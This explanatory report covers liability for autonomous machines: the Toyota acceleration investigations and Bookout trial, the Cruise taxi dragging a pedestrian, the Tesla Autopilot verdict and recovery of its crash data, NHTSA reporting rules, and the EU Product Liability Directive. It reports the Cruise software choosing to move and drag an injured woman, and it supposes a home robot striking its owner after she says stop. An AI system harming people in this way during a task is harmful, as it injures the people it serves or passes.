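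In one pedal from a complaint car, a tin whisker, a hair-like crystal that can grow from tin plating, had partially shorted the two sensors together. In tests with this fault, the car responded jerkily when the driver pressed the pedal slowly, and it could reach full throttle, but releasing the pedal still closed the throttle.

NASA identified two hypothetical failures that could cause large, unintended throttle openings without a fault code. In one, two electrical faults in the pedal sensors would imitate a driver pressing the pedal. The computer would detect the faults unless both had precisely the right resistance and occurred in the right order. If such pairs of faults were happening on the road, many more cars should have had faults that did not meet these conditions and so triggered a code. Warranty records did not show this pattern. They contained only about 14 pedal-related codes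 per 100,000 Camrys.

The other possibility was a malfunction in the main processor that opened the throttle and left the fuel and ignition working normally, without being detected by the second processor that monitored it. The team found no path through the code that would produce this. It concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings in the complaints.

NHTSA also showed that a driver pressing the brake with 112 pounds of force could slow a six-cylinder Camry at 0.25 g from speeds of up to 30 mph, even with the throttle well open and no power assistance to the brakes. At that rate, the car would stop from 30 mph in about 37 metres. A driver who pressed the brake hard in a car park should therefore have felt the car slow down, even if the throttle had opened by itself. Many weaker drivers might not manage 112 pounds, but they would need that much only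 if they had used up the power assistance by pumping the brake.

### Failing to reproduce a fault

Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood announced the result more confidently than the engineers had. "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period," he said, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*. In a U.S. Department of Transportation press release, Michael Kirsch, who helped lead the NASA team, said only that it had found "no evidence" of such a cause. According to NASA's report, the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of testing can prove that such complex software has no errors.

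Even if an electronic fault had caused every reported incident, Toyota's tests of complete systems would probably not have produced one. NASA put the reporting rate at about one incident per 1.4 billion miles, and Toyota reported 35 million miles of these tests between 2005 and 2010. At that rate, Toyota should have expected only 0.025 incidents (35 million divided by 1.4 billion). If drivers reported only one incident in ten, the expected number would rise to 0.25, so the most likely result would still be none. Toyota also reported 11 million hours of tests on separate software modules, but such tests can miss faults that arise when modules interact.

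NASA could look for the fault directly, which made its negative result much more informative than Toyota's mileage. But its search left out faults related to timing margins and did not evaluate the processes Toyota used to manage hazards. The engineers could not watch the inside of the engine computer as it ran. They also had no way to recover the state of the software before an incident, and the recorder in the 2005 Camry did not store data from before a crash.

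Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consulting firm critical of both studies, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to determine how the two agencies had reached their conclusions. NHTSA had removed confidential material from the published reports. According to Circuits Assembly's *Tin Whiskers a Culprit in Toyota UA*, the firm also claimed that Toyota and its experts, including the consultancy Exponent, had heavily influenced the studies. NASA depended on Toyota for information about the design, but it also had the code and tested the cars itself.

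### *Bookout v. Toyota*

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma in a 2005 Camry when, by her account, the car sped up and the brakes did not stop it. It ran down the exit ramp and into an embankment. Her friend Barbara Schwarz died, and Bookout spent five months recovering. She and Schwarz's family sued Toyota, and the case went to trial in October 2013.

Michael Barr, an engineer who specialised in embedded software, the kind that runs inside machines, was the software expert for people suing Toyota. He writes in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013) that he blogged about NASA's report in early 2011 and that the plaintiffs' lawyers hired him about six months later. The litigation gave him and his team access to Toyota's source code in a secured room, and they spent far longer with it than NASA had.

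The main processor in the 2005 Camry's engine computer ran 24 small programs, called tasks, and its operating system kept a list in memory of which tasks were active. Barr's theory was that if a single bit (a one or zero) in this list changed, a task could stop while the rest of the computer carried on. One task calculated how far to open the throttle. If it stopped at the wrong moment, the throttle could stay open whatever the driver did with the accelerator.

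The computer had safeguards against this kind of failure, but Barr argued that they had gaps. The same task ran several of the safety checks, so they would stop with it. If the driver was already touching the brake when the task stopped, a backup check might not cut the power until she took her foot completely off the pedal, which few people would do in a runaway car. NASA had listed error-correcting memory among the system's protections, but Barr testified that the main processor in the 2005 Camry did not have it. NASA had also noted that the software kept several copies of important throttle data, but Barr said it kept no backup copy of the task list.

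Barr's team tested the theory by deliberately stopping a task, and in one test a Camry accelerated past 90 mph. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, supported Barr with evidence about Toyota's design methods. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013) records his testimony on single points of failure, meaning parts whose failure alone can cause danger.

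Nobody had a record of a bit changing in Bookout's car. The main physical evidence was two black skid marks on the exit ramp, which the plaintiffs said she had left by pulling the parking brake. "Toyota just couldn't explain those away," her lawyer, Graham Esdale, told Safety Research & Strategies (2013).

Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator by mistake and braked too late. In a separate federal case two months earlier, the company had asked the court to exclude Barr's report, arguing that it introduced a new defect theory, according to a National Law Journal article reposted by Benjaminson (2014). The plaintiffs in that case replied that Barr was only supplementing earlier testimony.

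On 24 October 2013 the Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable. *Toyota's killer firmware* (Dunn, 2013) linked the verdict to the central role of the engine computer's software in the trial. The jury awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's family, and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard for others. It could then have added punitive damages, but the two sides settled first. Jurors stayed behind to discuss the trial, and Esdale, the winning lawyer, left convinced that they had been ready to punish the company. That was his impression, and the jurors may have had different reasons for their votes.

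### How both conclusions could be reasonable

NASA and the jury answered different questions. NASA looked for a weakness that could realistically explain complaints from many cars, and it used the word "finding" only for conclusions it could support with both tests and evidence from real cars. The plaintiffs had to show the jury only that a defect had more likely than not caused one crash. One crash would not normally have been enough for NHTSA to order a recall.

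A hypothetical calculation shows how the two answers can be consistent. If 5% of reports like Bookout's resulted from an electronic fault and the rest from pedal errors, 40 cases would include no electronic faults about 13% of the time (0.95^40 ≈ 0.13), which is compatible with NHTSA's inspections. If the evidence from her crash were also 30 times as likely after an electronic fault as after a pedal error, the odds that a fault caused it would rise from 1:19 to 30:19, a probability of about 61%.

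| Share of reports due to electronic faults | Probability in this crash if the evidence favours a fault by 10 to 1 | Probability if it favours a fault by 30 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 23% |
| 5% | 34% | 61% |
| 20% | 71% | 88% |

A juror could accept everything NASA found and still vote for Bookout. But the table also shows that the conclusion depends heavily on numbers nobody knew. With a starting share of 1%, a fault would remain unlikely even with strong evidence from the crash. NHTSA's inspections are an imperfect guide to that share, since most of the 39 pedal errors it found began at 15 mph or less, and Bookout was leaving a highway. NHTSA had also looked for cars whose recorders stored data from before a crash, and Bookout's car had no such data.

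The strength of the crash evidence is just as uncertain. If Bookout pulled the parking brake, the skid marks show that she was trying to stop, but not where her right foot was. A driver who presses the accelerator thinking it is the brake may also pull the parking brake, because the car isn't slowing down.

### Objections to each side's reasoning

*Bookout v. Toyota* did not establish whether the throttle had opened by itself, or how. The verdict held Toyota liable without identifying a changed bit or a faulty line of code as the cause. A 2016 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, whose author had expected a convincing case, called Barr's theory of causation flawed and "not credible". It insisted that software trials need the same standard of proof as other civil trials.

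Barr showed that the software could fail dangerously, but such a failure may be extremely rare. Poor programming practice makes errors more likely but does not prove that one occurred on that exit ramp. A fault that leaves no trace can also explain almost any crash, so a manufacturer has no obvious way to disprove it. In a federal Toyota case, the judge admitted expert evidence on coding practices and alternative designs but excluded parts that were irrelevant or unreliable, according to Midpage's *In re Toyota Motor Corp*.

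The plaintiffs had paid their experts, and Koopman (2014) discloses in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* that he testified for them. But Toyota's design was partly why there was no record of the failure. If courts had required such a record, no driver of a 2005 Camry could have won, because the car did not keep one.

NHTSA's reasoning risked becoming circular. According to a National Academies review, the agency sorted complaints using criteria from Pollard and Sussman's report. Under those criteria, a driver who said the brakes had failed had probably pressed the wrong pedal. But if a software fault opened the throttle while a driver was braking, she would make much the same complaint, and NHTSA might set it aside before anyone examined the car.

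The crash recorders provided a more independent check, but their pedal readings come from the car's own electronics, so a software fault could in principle corrupt them too. NHTSA compared the readings with separate instruments on a test track and with physical evidence from crashes, and found that they agreed with both. The crash comparisons are more persuasive than the track tests, which used cars that were working properly. In a crash, a faulty recorder would have had to produce a false record that matched the scene.

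The evidence suggests that pedal error caused most of the car-park incidents and trapped pedals caused most of the long, high-speed ones. It does not rule out rare electronic failures, and one may have caused Bookout's crash. Even if Barr was right, a changed bit would be a fault, not a decision by the car to act against its driver.

Engineers could reduce the danger without establishing the cause. A brake override returns the engine to idle when the driver presses the brake and accelerator together, and NASA called it a broad defence against electronic, software and mechanical failures. Toyota added one to recalled cars with keyless ignition, and NHTSA considered requiring it in new cars. An override would not help a driver who was pressing only the accelerator, and one based on software could fail along with the software it was meant to correct.

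## Cruise and Tesla: crashes whose records the company held

Unlike the 2005 Camry in the Oklahoma case, many newer cars record camera images, radar readings and software commands from before a crash, and some send them to the manufacturer within minutes. The company may know more about a crash than the police, the regulator or the people who were hurt. One state regulator waited 11 days for the full video after a driverless Cruise taxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. After a Tesla on Autopilot killed a woman in Florida, her family's experts needed more than five years to recover the data.

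### What companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) imposes the main reporting duty in the United States. It took effect on 16 June 2025, lasts until April 2028, and applies to dozens of named carmakers, software developers, parts suppliers and fleet operators. It covers automated driving systems, like the one Cruise's taxis used, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers "Level 2" driver assistance, like Tesla's Autopilot, which can steer and control speed while a human keeps watching the road.

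| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A tow truck removes a vehicle | Report within five days | No report |
| Lesser property damage | Report by the 15th of the next month if the damage exceeds $1,000, or if the car crashed alone or struck something | No report |

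A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the system switched itself off just before impact. A crash also counts if someone merely alleges that the car contributed to it, for example by braking so sharply that two other cars collided.

The deadlines run from the moment the company hears of the crash, whether from a customer, a lawsuit or a news article. It must report even if it has not checked the facts, and for the more serious crashes it must send an update if it later learns something materially different. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

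Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. NHTSA will not protect the rest, because police reports and crash databases already make such facts public. The narrative is the item most likely to explain what the car did. Without it, an outsider may learn that a car hit a pedestrian in a certain month, but little about how the crash happened.

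### Why raw crash counts mislead

NHTSA publishes the reports on its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which warns about most of the ways readers could misinterpret them. A report may repeat a customer's unverified claim. The company must pass on new information it receives but doesn't have to look for more. The same crash can appear several times, because companies file updates and two companies may know different things about it. Since 2025 only one company usually has to report each crash, and NHTSA adds a code that links related reports, but a wrong or missing vehicle number can break the link.

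The counts also depend on how well each company can detect crashes. Suppose companies A and B each have 100 reportable crashes, A in 100 million miles and B in 50 million. A's cars send crash data automatically, so A learns of 95. B relies on its customers and learns of 30. In the published figures, A looks about three times as dangerous as B, although its true crash rate is half as high. Dividing by mileage would not correct this, since A would still show 0.95 crashes per million miles and B 0.6. In any case, the order does not require companies to submit their mileage or fleet size.

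The reports are more useful as leads than as statistics. In a May 2026 notice seeking approval to keep collecting the reports, NHTSA called these crashes "a primary source of information" about possible defects. Consumer Reports agrees in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that mandatory reporting remains essential. No comparable federal order covers humanoid robots.

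### From a crash report to a recall

If reports or complaints suggest a defect, NHTSA can open a preliminary evaluation and ask the manufacturer for records of similar events. It may then move to an engineering analysis, which involves more detailed testing and data. Most manufacturers recall the vehicles voluntarily if NHTSA seems likely to find a defect at this stage. To force a recall, NHTSA must make an initial decision, hear the manufacturer's response and issue a final order. It may then have to defend the order in court under the 1975 test, which requires a significant number of failures.

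Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is a driver-assistance system, despite its name. By July 2026, NHTSA had moved its investigation of how the system handles poor visibility to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Electrek, a news site often critical of Tesla, described this as one step from a forced recall, but a hearing would come first, and possibly a court case.

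On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child who had run into the road near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child had minor injuries. Within days, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of whether the car had been cautious enough so close to a school. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to its own model, an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If so, the software made the injury less severe. But these figures came from the company, and they do not show whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph there.

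A recall can also begin without a crash. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because their software could let them drive past stopped school buses. NHTSA had begun investigating after a media report of one such incident in Atlanta. The General Order had not required Waymo to report the incident because nobody had been hit.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a woman was crossing a downtown street against the signal when a car with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then moved off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries. The driver of the other car fled.

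Exponent, the engineering consultancy that had also worked for Toyota, examined the taxi's logs for Cruise and found why the taxi had moved a second time. The software had detected a collision but wrongly classified it as an impact on the side of the taxi. After a side impact, it was designed to move the taxi out of the lane rather than keep it stopped.

No part had broken and nobody was steering, so the dragging was much closer to a contrary decision than anything NASA found in a Toyota. The software ran as its makers had built it and selected a movement that injured someone. But it selected that movement based on a false reading of her position, and it didn't override a command, because nobody had told the taxi to stay still. The woman was a bystander, but an operator caught under the taxi would have been in the same danger.

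By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate its dealings with the authorities. In video calls that day, Cruise staff played or tried to play footage of the whole event for officials, but did not mention the dragging. The law firm said they meant to let the video "speak for itself", and that poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the footage it saw had ended when the taxi first stopped. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video.

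Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA and out of the footage it showed to journalists. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar response with a risk of serious injury might occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, Cruise should have expected between 0.05 and 0.5 such events in the roughly 5 million miles its fleet had driven without a human driver, but one had occurred.

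The penalties were small and concerned what Cruise had disclosed, not how its taxi had driven. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, settled with Cruise for $112,500 in June 2024. In September, NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for the incomplete crash reports and required at least two years of additional reporting. In November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and the prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Cruise met its commitments for three years. Losing its permits did Cruise far more damage, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business.

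Cruise's admission seems to conflict with Quinn Emanuel's findings. In January 2024 the firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that employees had intended to mislead anyone. Cruise was paying the firm, which is one reason to treat its findings with caution. The prosecutors could compel evidence, but a company may accept a settlement to avoid a trial. Whether or not employees intended to mislead them, the regulators learned of the dragging late because they had relied on Cruise's staff to tell them what the video contained.

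### The Tesla crash near Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the car's speed as about 62 mph, while Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a summary for law students, gives 65.

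McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which stopped the car's cruise control from braking. To that extent, the car did what its operator told it. The case against Tesla was that Autopilot should not have been available on that road, and should have done more to keep McGee's eyes on the road and to warn him or brake. These claims are about a machine that did too little, so they do not fit the definition of autonomy risk very well.

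Benavides Leon's estate sued in April 2021, and Angulo sued in August 2022. Their lawyers wanted the "snapshot", a package of camera, radar and software data that a Tesla compiles after a crash and sends to the company. From a snapshot, Tesla can produce an augmented video that shows what the car's systems were detecting and commanding. Such a video would answer many of the questions that nobody could answer about Jean Bookout's Camry.

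### How the plaintiffs recovered the data

Judge Beth Bloom recounted the snapshot's history in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found video from the forward-facing cameras and some diagnostic logs, but said it could not find a snapshot. It had searched its servers by the ID number of the car's Autopilot computer and by the trip number, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla told the court that it had already handed over all the car log data it had.

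The Florida Highway Patrol still had two of the car's computers, which the plaintiffs obtained in August 2024. Both sides inspected them on 30 October. Tesla extracted more log data but no snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered the entire package from the Autopilot computer, along with evidence that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla accepted that it had held the data since the case began.

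Alan Moore, an accident reconstruction engineer working for the plaintiffs, led the recovery, which succeeded even though the car had apparently deleted its copy. Electrek (2025), which drew on the trial transcript, reports that the car uploaded the package within about three minutes of the crash and then deleted the local file. Deleting a file often removes only the entry that points to it, and the contents survive until something else overwrites them. If the car had been driven again, or if Tesla had taken its computers away, there might have been nothing left to recover.

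The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot, trying to delete it and steering the police investigator away from it. They asked Judge Bloom to declare that they had won, or at least to treat the car as defective without further proof. Tesla called its failure to find the data a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. In April 2025 the judge found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld or destroyed data on purpose. She also found that the failure had not harmed the plaintiffs' case, because they now had all the data they had requested and the trial was three months away. She ordered Tesla to pay the legal and expert costs caused by its "negligent failure" to find the data.

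Electrek describes the same events as years of "deception and misdirection". Judge Bloom, who had read the depositions, did not reach that conclusion, but bad faith requires a very high standard of proof, so her ruling does not confirm every detail of Tesla's account. Some later coverage has mixed up two cases. Electrek wrote in July 2026 that the trial judge had sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Those words match an order in a different lawsuit, in a Florida state court, reported by CleanTechnica (2025). The judge in that case found that Tesla had deliberately disregarded two 2023 orders to hand over documents. Tesla produced 123,000 pages of the requested material four days before the hearing on its conduct.

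### What the experts and the jury made of it

The plaintiffs said the recovered logs would let them prove that the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away. At 62 mph, the car would cover that distance in about 3.9 seconds. Hard braking at 0.8 g would have stopped it in about 160 feet, so in principle it had room to stop. According to Quimbee, Autopilot had also detected the stop sign. But a log entry for an object does not mean the software had classified it as something to brake for. Tesla had designed the automatic braking to respond to hazards in the car's own lane, and the Tahoe was parked off the road.

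Moore and Mary Cummings, an engineering professor who studies automation, told the jury about three shortcomings in the design. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it had not designed the system for, although it could have blocked this by location. It checked the driver's attention through the steering wheel rather than a camera. The emergency braking ignored objects outside the lane.

In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that no car on sale in 2019 had all of these features and that tests of the most advanced models showed that none could have avoided the crash at McGee's speed. It called the experts' opinions speculation because neither expert had shown that a different design would have changed McGee's behaviour. This objection is serious because the plaintiffs had to prove that a defect caused the injuries. But if McGee had been locked out of Autopilot on that road, he would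 have had to steer and might not have reached for the phone. Nobody can test what he would have done, so the jurors had to judge what he would probably have done.

Judge Bloom had sent the case to trial in June 2025. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* suggested before the verdict that jurors might blame the designers of a system sold as a step towards autonomy more readily than its flawed users. In August the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee.

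The jury put total compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's 33% share was roughly $43 million. McGee had settled separately with both plaintiffs, according to Fortune (2025). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

The missing snapshot may have affected the size of the award, because a jury has reason to distrust a company's other statements when it loses records and is later shown to have had them. The judge ruled at the end of the evidence that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. Cummings later told the press she thought the jury had understood the punitive damages as a response to a cover-up, and Tesla quotes this in its motion as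 a reason for a new trial. Her comment is one witness's impression, and the jurors gave no reasons.

### Where the appeal stands

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and business groups including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*) also filed supporting briefs that month.

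In September the estate and Angulo answered that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal was undecided then, so the verdict may not survive in its present form.

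The punitive damages are more vulnerable to challenge than the rest of the verdict. Florida law allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to allow them in *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner*, another fatal Autopilot case, and Tesla argues that the two records are practically identical. Even if the plaintiffs meet that standard, the states say that a Florida cap limits punitive damages to three times the compensation that Tesla owes, or about $128 million. Tesla argues that the US Constitution allows no more than an amount equal to that compensation, about $43 million. A reduction on any of these grounds would not affect the finding of defect.

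### What a regulator can compel and what a plaintiff can obtain

NHTSA can order any company to file reports or answer specific questions, without a lawsuit and before anyone has been hurt. It can ask about a whole fleet, so it might discover that the same software had misclassified several collisions. The weakness of this process is that the company writes the report. Cruise left the dragging out of its account to NHTSA, even though the agency had all the authority it needed over the company.

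A plaintiff gets evidence through discovery, the stage before trial in which each side must hand over relevant material that the other requests. Lawyers can question employees under oath and have their own experts examine the machine. If a company disobeys the court's orders, the judge can treat disputed facts as proved or even decide the case against it. But the plaintiff has to know what to ask for, wait for the answers and pay experts to check them.

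| | NHTSA | A plaintiff in discovery |
|---|---|---|
| When it can begin | Before or after an injury | After filing a lawsuit |
| Scope | All of a company's vehicles | Material relevant to the claims |
| Checking the company's account | Further orders and a defect investigation | Sworn testimony, experts and inspection of the car |
| Penalty for holding back | Fines and referral to prosecutors | Costs, or in extreme cases loss of the lawsuit |
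| Who sees the result | The public, except for confidential items | The parties, and the public if the evidence comes out at trial |
| Time taken in these cases | 11 days until California's DMV had the Cruise video | Five and a half years from the Tesla crash to the snapshot |

The last row makes the regulators look more effective than they were, because the DMV only had to obtain a video that other officials already knew about. Physical custody mattered more than legal power in the Tesla case, where the plaintiffs could contradict Tesla because a police force had kept the car's computers. When a company owns the machine, as Cruise did and as a business that leases out humanoid robots would, it may hold both the original record and the only copy. European product liability law addresses this problem differently, with rules on disclosure and on what a court may presume when evidence is missing.

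### The companies' arguments

Tesla's main argument concerns the driver, McGee, who admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. He had never read the owner's manual, and in the 75 seconds before impact the car gave him four visual warnings and one audible one. According to Tesla, any safety feature may embolden a few reckless people while protecting many others, so a manufacturer that has to pay for the reckless ones may stop offering the feature.

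The argument would be stronger with figures for how many crashes Autopilot prevents and how many it contributes to, and Tesla is in the best position to supply them. The argument also treats McGee's inattention as an outside event. Under the 1975 test for vehicle defects, ordinary use includes foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that a driver will trust a system called Autopilot and look away. Florida juries apply a different test, but these jurors found both McGee and Tesla at fault, and gave McGee twice as much of the blame. *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026) reports that a group of plaintiffs' lawyers rejects the claim about innovation altogether and says that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products.

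Companies have a fair case for keeping details confidential when they would help a competitor, such as exactly where and when a system is meant to work. The General Order allows for this, and NHTSA still sees the full text. But the public may not. The dragging in San Francisco is the kind of fact that belongs in the narrative, and a company could keep it from the public by successfully claiming confidentiality.

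The complaint about raw counts is the best supported of the three, because NHTSA makes it too. Tesla raised a version of it at trial when it objected to evidence of other Autopilot crashes. Judge Bloom admitted evidence of some of these crashes even though the plaintiffs had not shown that they were substantially similar to McGee's. She told the jurors to treat them only as evidence of what Tesla knew, and not to infer that a defect had caused any of them. Tesla doubts that jurors can separate those two uses. The companies could answer much of the criticism by publishing the miles driven with each version of their software alongside the crashes, in a form that outsiders could check.

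## The EU Product Liability Directive: when a court may presume a defect

When Tesla failed to find its crash data, the Florida judge made it pay costs but did not treat the car as defective. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, requires a court to presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. It covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, which left products from that day under neither the old law nor the new one, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.) Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, so both directives will apply for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

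Under the Directive, someone who proves a defect, an injury and a causal link between them can claim compensation even if the manufacturer was not at fault. Companies cannot claim for their own losses, but an employee injured by a robot at work can.

### Software that learns after sale

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a manufacturer that builds it into a robot is liable for the software's defects. Judges deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning or acquire new features after sale.

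The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explains how lawmakers expected courts to apply the rules. In the final text before publication, it makes manufacturers responsible for any resulting harm if they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

An injured person therefore has much less need to show whether a fault or a contrary decision caused the harm. A robot that strikes its owner may be less safe than people are entitled to expect whether its software crashed or its controller selected the movement while running as built. If a defect such as a security weakness let an intruder interfere with the robot, the interference does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

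A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. But it cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software within its control, and a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The preamble extends this reasoning to machine-learning algorithms. A company that can still update a robot will therefore find it hard to avoid liability by arguing that the defect came from what the robot learned after it was sold.

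### What the claimant must show and what the court may presume

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, to the standard set by national law. Article 9 of the Directive requires the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal once she has sued and presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its data, and the court can require a version that is easy to understand, which matters when a log consists of millions of sensor readings. The defendant can also request evidence from her. Article 9 does not provide for questioning employees under oath, which American discovery allows.

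Article 10 lists the situations in which the court presumes part of the claimant's case. The Directive states that the defendant may rebut each presumption but not how, so the last column of the table gives illustrative rebuttals.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | How a manufacturer might rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | A defect | Other evidence that the product was safe |
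| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | Proof that the product was just as safe despite the breach |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | A defect | Proof that something outside the product caused the event |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link | Proof that something else caused the damage |
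| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | Evidence that makes another explanation more likely |

The presumption for "excessive difficulty" is the most relevant to learned controllers. Under the preamble, courts should consider how complex the product, the technology (such as machine learning), the data and the causal link are. The claimant must argue why proof is too difficult, but does not have to prove the difficulty or explain how the AI system works.

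The claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is "likely", which the Directive does not define. The preamble contrasts this with national standards of proof, which often require a high degree of probability. In the hypothetical calculation for Jean Bookout's Camry, strong crash evidence raised the probability of an electronic fault to about 61%. A court that requires a high degree of probability would normally reject such a claim, but could uphold it under this presumption. The presumption may make little difference in Ireland, where civil claimants ordinarily need to show only that their claim is more likely than not to be true.

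### A home robot strikes its owner

Suppose a woman in Germany buys a newly released household humanoid in March 2027. A learned controller selects its movements. In June, while unloading the dishwasher next to it, she tells it to stop, but its arm swings round and breaks her cheekbone. A kitchen camera records the blow without sound. When she complains, the manufacturer says the event log is unavailable.

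She has three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer. She submits her hospital records, the video and reports from two other owners whose robots made similar movements. This evidence probably makes her claim plausible enough for disclosure, though it does not prove a defect.

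She then asks the court to order disclosure of the log, any copy on the company's servers, the records of remote sessions, the dates of software updates and the tests of the stop function. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*, on the government's draft, lists design records, testing materials and product monitoring data as evidence a court could order. The final law's disclosure rules also cover third parties, such as software suppliers and market surveillance authorities, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). If an authority had already obtained the robot's safety-decision records under the Machinery Regulation, she could ask the court for those too, although the manufacturer might object that they exist only for compliance checks.

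If the manufacturer has the log but withholds it after a court orders its disclosure, the court must presume that the robot is defective. Confidentiality would not excuse the refusal, because the court can restrict who sees the log.

If the robot never kept a log, the manufacturer has no log to disclose under Article 9, which covers only evidence at its disposal. Under the preamble, a missing logging function is grounds for presuming a defect only if EU or national law required the function, so the owner would have to find such a law. The Machinery Regulation requires safety decisions to be recorded, but that duty may not apply to a home robot or to its ordinary controller.

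If the manufacturer deleted the log after her complaint, a court would probably treat the deletion as a failure to disclose, because a company could otherwise avoid the presumption by destroying evidence. The Directive does not address deletion directly, however. Routine deletion before anyone complained is harder to hold against the company.

The log may also still be in the robot's memory, as the Tesla snapshot was in the car's computer. This owner still has the robot, and if she switches it off and leaves it off, an expert may be able to recover the log.

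Suppose the robot never kept a log and no law required one. The owner can argue that the blow was an obvious malfunction. The preamble's example of one is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, and a household robot that hits someone in the face during housework seems similar. But the manufacturer could answer that a silent video does not show whether she had asked the robot to pass her something and then leaned into its path.

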